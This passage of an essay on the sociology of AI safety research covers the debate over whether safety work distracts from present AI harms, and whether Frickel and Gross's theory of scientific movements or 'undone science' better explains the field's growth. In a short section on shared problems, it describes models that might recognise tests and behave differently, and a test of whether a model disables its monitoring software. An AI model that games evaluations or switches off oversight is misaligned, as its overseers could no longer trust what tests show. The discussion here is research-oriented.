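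Levels of public concern also don't show how money is allocated. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar point. It says the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker but supports the same conclusion. One analysis of Google searches from 2022 and 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, found that interest in existential risk mostly had no clear effect on interest in present harms or in the people who campaign about them. As interest in existential risk rose, searches for copyright fell somewhat, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, increased by about as much. The method assumes that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of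 search, which is hard to believe for a year as busy as 2023.

Campaigners against catastrophic risk may have a reason to publicize present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. A campaign that took this advice would draw attention to the harms that critics say it hides.

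### Research money

For donors, the claim depends on what they would have funded instead. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes AI safety as one of a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. If Coefficient stopped funding it, much of the money would probably go to the others, which include malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Coefficient would also be unlikely to fund present-harms research instead, because Berger's principle is to leave causes to other foundations that already support them.

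The two fields have mostly had different donors. Between 2017 and 2022, an AI ethics program at MIT and Harvard received $26 million from Luminate, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and the Knight and Hewlett foundations, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*. None of these donors is among AI safety's largest funders. The fields' donors do overlap somewhat, since Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network have both supported EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that studies how models make decisions.

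Donors to present-harms research also kept funding it after extinction risk from AI became news in the spring of 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. These are only two organizations, and foundations may decide on grants long before they announce them, but the later Humanity AI pledge also suggests that such donors have not lost interest.

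At least one AI safety donor, Jaan Tallinn, now also funds work that promotes fairness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* explains that since 2024 his fund has had separate evaluators for applications that promote fairness. The document calls fairness crucial to humanity's survival, so worry about extinction seems to have led Tallinn towards this cause rather than away from it. However, fairness grants do not necessarily fund research on present harms.

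Critics could still be right if only a small share of safety money came at the expense of work on present harms, because safety donors give so much more. They gave about $550 million in 2025. If 5% of that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, that work lost $27.5 million, more than a quarter of what Humanity AI has pledged for an average year. Nobody has shown that the share is as high as 5%.

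A direct trade-off is more likely within a government or company, because each could pay for both kinds of work from a single budget. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from existing products. The distraction argument predicts this pattern. But technology companies were cutting many kinds of staff at the time, and might have cut these teams anyway. Internal budgets could show whether managers moved money from trust and safety to AI safety, but companies rarely publish them.

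### Researchers' careers

To test the claim about careers, somebody would have to ask new safety researchers what they would otherwise have done, or follow people who changed fields. Roytburg and Miller's data cover only what people have published. Of the 20,690 authors in their sample, 46.5% had only safety keywords in their papers, 35.1% had only ethics keywords, and 18.3% had both. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had both.

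Some of that increase occurs because an author with more papers has more chances to match a keyword from each list. Still, many researchers evidently can work on either subject, so one field could draw people from the other. But the same figure suggests that working on safety doesn't stop people from working on ethics.

AI safety and AI ethics both lose people to companies. Employees of EleutherAI have tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. A graduate who turns down a safety fellowship may therefore go into capabilities research rather than AI ethics.

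### Policymakers' time

Lazar and Nelson wrote as governments were setting their first priorities for advanced AI. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models and was planning an international summit on AI safety. Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that a purely technical agenda could not answer the critical questions. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying AI together with the people and institutions that use it.

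The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concentrated on catastrophic risks. The government said existing international processes and national policies were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation. In a speech that coincided with the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) reads the remark as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety.

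Later policy has been mixed:

- President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered civil rights and jobs as well as biological threats. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so both kinds of protection ended together.
- The US AI Safety Institute began with a mandate that ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills, as Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reported.
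- The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts uses such as facial recognition and automated hiring, and also requires developers of the most capable models to manage large-scale risks.
- California enacted a law on catastrophic risks from advanced models in September 2025 and one on companion chatbots about two weeks later.
- Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias.

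California's two laws are good evidence that a legislature can deal with both subjects in one session. Critics' best example is Britain, where a public body with unusual access to AI models chose to leave out bias, one of their main concerns. But the institute also took on crimes that people already commit with AI, including making images of child sexual abuse. To show that its narrow remit caused neglect, critics would need to find work on bias that British regulators would have done without the institute, or that the government would have given the institute if it had not put catastrophic risk first.

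### The opposite charge

Some AI safety researchers complain that focusing on present harms draws attention away from catastrophic risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different problems and need different names. He guessed that people who study bias were broadening the word "safety" to kill off efforts to prevent extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked only that people name the particular risk they mean.

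Nelson replied that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used "safety" broadly, and that Britain had narrowed its meaning. Yudkowsky offered no evidence about his opponents' motives. His worry about the effect is more reasonable, since an agency that takes on more duties without more staff has less time for each.

Concern about other harms has also helped defeat a bill on catastrophic risk. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's 2024 safety bill, he objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller, specialized ones might do as much damage. Swoboda and colleagues note that he also cited the burden on the state's companies, which may have been the stronger reason. He signed several bills on deepfakes that year.

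Albergotti feared that joining the two subjects would make catastrophic risk a partisan issue. The Trump administration dropped both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to researchers, which fits that prediction, but it also wanted fewer restrictions on AI and so had reason to drop both anyway. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that separating the subjects could let companies talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

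The opposite charge, that work on present harms takes money and attention from AI safety, needs the same kinds of evidence as the distraction argument and has no more of it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help test it, since one group read only about immediate harms, but their article gives effect sizes only for reading about existential risk.

### Problems that both fields share

If one project can serve both fields, a donor does not have to choose between them. Lazar helped organize a Stanford workshop in November 2023 that brought the two groups together, according to Stanford HAI (2024). In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) propose that researchers look for shared problems without trying to merge their communities or philosophies.

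Researchers collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Only 59 papers seriously connected the two fields, and 32 mainly attacked the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

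These classifications are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's, and agreement improved after the two researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores. The classifications also leave open how funding affects the divide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that both researchers evaluated fairness applications for Tallinn's fund in 2025, so they have inside experience of one attempt to fund both safety and fairness work.

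One shared problem they identify is whether tests of AI show what people think they show. Suppose an employer wants a model to screen job applicants. An ethics researcher gives the model 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and the model gives both applications in each pair the same score. A safety researcher puts the same model in a simulated office where it could switch off the software that monitors it, and it doesn't switch it off.

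Both results could be misleading because the model may have recognized the test. To find out, the researchers could compare its behavior in tests with records of its real work, make the tests more like those records, and look in its internal computations for signs that it can distinguish tests from real work. They would disagree only about which behavior to count as a failure. A method that worked would make both tests more trustworthy, and both researchers would need the same records from the company.

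Other problems have no such overlap. If officials in Allegheny County investigate a family after a model gives it a high risk score, the family needs to know that the score exists, what produced it, and who can overrule it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that concern about the lack of any way to challenge automated decisions appears mostly in ethics papers, and concern about AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves mostly in safety papers.

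A better appeals process to get the family a hearing and a way to contain a self-improving system are separate projects, and progress on one would not help with the other, even though both problems could be called "human oversight". A funder who can afford only one has to leave the other undone.

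## Whether a theory of scientific movements describes AI safety better

The concept of undone science explains why scientists leave a question unstudied. It explains much less about how a neglected question becomes an established field, as parts of AI safety research have. Sociologists have a separate theory of how that happens, and it treats having high-status advocates as normal.

### Frickel and Gross's theory

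Scott Frickel, the first author of the 2010 paper on undone science, had earlier developed a theory of scientific movements with the sociologist Neil Gross. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) tries to explain when new ideas in research gain followers, prestige and a secure place in institutions. It defines a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program against resistance from other scholars. Research that meets no resistance is ordinary scientific work under this definition. A movement is also organized, competes for money and attention, and lasts for a limited time.

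The theory has four propositions, which Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) quotes in full. In plainer words:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their time.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it can get key resources, such as money and jobs.
3. It is more likely to succeed when its members have places to meet and win over potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and university departments.
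4. Its success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already in the field.

Frickel and Gross expect a movement's leaders to have high status because breaking with the mainstream can ruin a career. Older scholars with secure posts have the freedom and resources to take that risk, according to *R5* (2023), a reader's detailed notes on the article. "Status" here means standing among scholars, so a movement can have eminent leaders and still serve people with little power. In a 2019 article cited in Concept Cartography's *scientific/intellectual movement (sim)*, Koskinen and Rolin apply the theory to the movements that became gender studies, disability studies and indigenous studies.

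MIRI, an early AI safety organization, took an interest in the theory while the field of AI safety was still small. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed Frickel for the institute's website in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014). Frickel said that in practical terms the theory was something like a recipe, still under development, for experts who want to change science together. He thought its most obvious users were academics who wanted to redirect their own field. He also said that new ideas win because their supporters build networks and alliances, not simply because they are the best ideas.

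Neither Frickel nor Muehlhauser mentioned AI in the interview. MIRI published many interviews with scholars in those years, so this one doesn't show that anybody used Frickel's theory to build AI safety. But Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy the following year and later oversaw its grants on AI governance, so at least one person who helped fund the field had studied how fields grow.

### From the fringe to respectability

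A high-status researcher complained about AI long before any movement formed. In a 1960 essay that Wang quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would come closer to dominance as they became more efficient. Wiener was famous, but for forty years nobody organized a research program around his worry.

The people who eventually did had little standing in AI research. According to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, MIRI began in 2000 to speed up the development of highly capable AI. It turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realized such a system might harm or even exterminate humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, had no university degree. Critics complained that only a minority of people at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the other early center, had a background in technical AI research.

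Most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently, the AI professor David Krueger said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability, compared their reaction to people's suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the field's bad reputation.

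Some established scholars did support the early field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Oxford institute, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened a research center at Berkeley in 2016. But the field's reputation changed most in 2023. Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him, left Google and spoke about the risks. Then hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

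Supporters had announced the change much earlier. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) described the field as becoming mainstream after early years when people regarded it as science fiction or pseudoscience. One of its authors, Roman Yampolskiy, had coined the name "AI safety engineering" in 2010, so he was not a neutral judge. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still called AI safety a nascent community, with regular workshops at larger conferences but no conference of its own. Counts of papers for 2019 support the later date.

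So the first proposition fits AI safety's origins badly. One exception doesn't refute it, because Frickel and Gross claim only that a movement is "more likely" to emerge when eminent scholars complain. They could also point to Bostrom, but he was eminent in philosophy and wanted to change research in computer science. Hinton and Bengio's support helps explain why the movement grew after 2023, but it already existed by then.

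Frickel and Gross do allow for newcomers. Understanding Society gives the example of women and African American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that its accepted wisdom did not match their experience. By contrast, most of AI safety's first advocates never entered computer science departments. They built their own institutions and argued from outside.

Undone science describes those years better. MIRI, a non-profit, asked for research that it thought would benefit everyone, and the people who controlled AI research considered the subject unserious. But some of that research may have been impossible at the time, rather than neglected, because there were no capable AI models to experiment on. MIRI's people also had some connections, and even then the movement could reach rich people more easily than professors. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel,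 MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor.

### Money, jobs and recruits

Since large donors arrived in 2015, AI safety has had the money that the second proposition calls for, but it did not take the university route that Frickel and Gross had in mind. According to *R5*, they consider money and opportunities to publish the two fundamental resources, and they think a movement's members eventually need secure academic posts. Many safety researchers instead found jobs in companies and non-profits, and published on two websites of their own, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

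Funding also doesn't explain the timing. Safety papers were still rare at the main conferences in 2023, eight years after Elon Musk's gift, and then their share nearly tripled in a year. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and papers take months to write and review. Donors may have paid to train the people who were ready to respond, but the arrival of systems that worried other scientists explains the growth at least as well. Frickel and Gross recognize that outside events affect movements, but none of their four propositions concerns a change in the thing that scientists study.

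The third proposition, about places to recruit, fits much better. Open Philanthropy gave two people at Stanford more than $1.5 million to start an initiative that supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group. That group was one of dozens of university AI safety clubs that Open Philanthropy had helped within about a year, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Transformer reports that MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, received about twenty times as many applications as three years earlier and became almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

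The most detailed study of this recruiting is a 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues (she is not the Ahmed who counted companies' papers on responsible AI). They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community," with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a summary from Princeton CITP, the research center where they worked, they examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

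In Overthink's interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy. They read some of the same blogs and a small canon of books, including *Superintelligence*. The movement also set up its own funders, think tanks and polling organizations. Ahmed is a critic who once held a position at the AI Now Institute and thinks that universities and governments fell for hype. But supporters describe the same clubs, forums and training programs, and disagree with her mainly about whether they are good.

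The same features that help a movement recruit can also isolate it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 paper, concludes from the ethnography that close networks and shared jargon give the community influence but risk producing a monoculture, in which everyone makes the same mistakes. It proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders could check their claims. Krueger once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual conferences and journals, including that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods.

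Recruiting students is also different from persuading professors. Most of the recent papers are by people with no known tie to the movement's organizations, so its clubs and fellowships cannot directly account for those papers. Some of these people probably read something by a former club member or fellow.

### Making the danger a research problem

According to the theory's fourth proposition, a movement has to describe its worry in other scientists' terms to win them over. Early writers on AI safety often did this badly. Krueger wrote that unsupported claims on LessWrong, such as that AI systems would be "rational agents", led some established researchers to think the site's members were confident because they knew so little.

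*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented the same worry as an ordinary machine learning problem. Campos and Schiff call such experimental work one of the main ways AI safety entered mainstream academia. A researcher who found talk of superintelligence absurd could still want to know why a cleaning robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner. The other activities in Ahmed's study can have a similar effect. Forecasts attach a date and a probability to a vague fear, and prizes turn it into a defined task that people can attempt for a reward without accepting the movement's wider beliefs.

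Describing AI risk as a technical problem also made it harder for the public to take part. Campos and Schiff point out that anyone can eat less meat for the sake of animals or recycle for the sake of the environment, but few people can do advanced computer science. The early climate and animal welfare movements presented their causes as social problems, which gave the public something to do. AI safety's advocates mostly used their first decade of substantial funding to persuade elite institutions.

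Some have since changed course. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that advocates now pay for online videos, and that one *SciShow* episode sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI drew 1.8 million views. The fourth proposition covers only people inside a scholarly field, so it can't predict whether this public campaign will work. If the campaign grows, AI safety will look more like the environmental movements that the idea of undone science came from.

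### Genetic toxicology

The closest precedent for AI safety is genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals damage genes. Frickel wrote a history of the field before either theory appeared. Biologists had known since the 1920s that X-rays cause mutations, and they found in the 1940s that mustard gas does too. Meanwhile, industry sold thousands of new chemicals as drugs, pesticides and food additives, and hardly anybody tested whether these could cause genetic damage that children would inherit.

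In the late 1960s, a small group of biologists decided that this was a serious and perhaps global threat. Their leader was Alexander Hollaender, who had built up the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government radiation research center. His allies included Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who wrote a newspaper column. In 1969 they founded the Environmental Mutagen Society, and a new office at Oak Ridge began to collect everything published on chemicals that cause mutations.

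Frickel's *Chemical Consequences* describes these people as scientist-activists. They persuaded others that substances geneticists had used as laboratory tools were an environmental problem. They worked through existing research networks, recruited politicians as well as scientists, and raised money. Allen's (2005) review of the book adds that new laboratories, the environmental movement and the government's growing interest all helped. The case fits all four propositions, including the one about complaints from eminent people, which AI safety's origins do not fit.

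In the early 1970s, Bruce Ames of Berkeley gave the field a cheap test for whether a chemical causes mutations. It uses bacteria that cannot make histidine, a nutrient they need to grow. A researcher spreads them on a plate with very little histidine and adds the chemical, along with liver extract, because the liver can turn a harmless substance into a harmful one. Only bacteria that mutate and regain the ability to make histidine can form colonies. If many more colonies appear than on a plate without the chemical, the chemical causes mutations. The test takes about two days, and regulators in many countries now require tests of this kind for new drugs.

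Genetic toxicologists had this test about four years after founding their society. Fourteen years after MIRI turned to AI's dangers, safety research was still almost absent from the main conferences. The founders' status probably explains some of the difference, since Hollaender could begin the work in laboratories he already ran. But the toxicologists also had an easier problem. The chemicals they feared were already on sale, and bacteria can't recognize a test and behave differently, as an AI model might.

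Before 1969 this research met most of the conditions for undone science, even though it had eminent supporters. Hollaender could start the work, but he could not get thousands of chemicals tested on his own authority. The research fits the idea less well in that the people calling for it were mainly scientists, though many environmental campaigners were also worried about chemicals.

Some gaps remained despite this success. The new tests assessed one chemical at a time, the approach that Greenpeace later attacked, and did nothing to develop alternatives. The research also didn't always support the activists. According to the Science History Institute, the environmental movement treated Ames as a hero, but he later said that concern about chemicals was overblown. He argued that in high-dose animal tests, natural chemicals caused cancer about as often as synthetic ones. The original request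 still wasn't a mistake, because people needed the answer either way.

### Experts in the shadows

Frickel also studied experts who help a movement that other people lead. In *The Organization of Expert Activism*, Frickel, Torcasso and Anderson (2015) call this "shadow mobilization." They compared experts active in Louisiana's environmental justice movement with those in Washington State's alternative agriculture movement, and concluded that these experts' networks are a deliberate, collective response to accumulating risks. They also had to develop a way to find these experts, who are hard to see. *Embodied, embedded or both*, a later study by Frickel, Porcelli and colleagues, examined how well the training and jobs of scientists and professionals in Greater Boston predicted which of two local movements they joined.

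Some people in AI safety match this description, such as the OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter anonymously. People in this position can help a movement only while their employer doesn't know or doesn't mind.

The comparison fails for most of the field, though. In Louisiana, experts assisted residents who had a grievance, whereas in AI safety the experts themselves gave the speeches and wrote the open letters. Campos and Schiff found that even the largest public protest movement about AI risk was very small and consisted overwhelmingly of experts. Shadow mobilization may better describe research on present harms, when an academic helps tenants or welfare claimants challenge a piece of software.

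### Whether the two concepts compete

A theory of how fields grow can't show that the public needed them, because a sociologist could use it to explain the success of a harmful field as well as an excellent one. Frickel gave an example in the 2014 interview, when he said that people who deny climate change understood the value of organization before climate scientists did, and built a movement that was "tragically successful" at blocking policy. They had money, allies and a message that appealed to their audience.

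The theory also fits research on present harms, which has its own conferences, foundations and well-known professors. That research has done well with governments too, as Campos and Schiff report that official documents on AI strategy overwhelmingly include long sections on ethics. So the theory can't show which of the two fields was more neglected, or whether the neglect hurt anyone. Those are questions about undone science, and answering them requires evidence about the missing research rather than about the people who want it.

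The two concepts mostly apply to different questions, and the same research can be undone science at first and part of a successful scientific movement later. But they suggest different explanations for why some safety topics grew and others did not. Interpretability and control have had many of the same donors, training programs and forums, yet interpretability is the most common safety topic at the main conferences and control is one of the rarest. Access to money and recruits can't easily explain a gap that large. Undone science offers an explanation, because companies hold the models that control research needs and have little to gain from that research.

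Frickel and Gross could answer that interpretability appeals to ordinary scientific curiosity, so it was easier to present to other researchers. Control is also newer, and became a distinct topic only around the end of 2023. If its share of papers rises quickly as more people learn the methods, its newness was probably the main reason there were so few. If control papers stay rare while companies refuse outsiders the access they ask for, the undone science explanation will look stronger.
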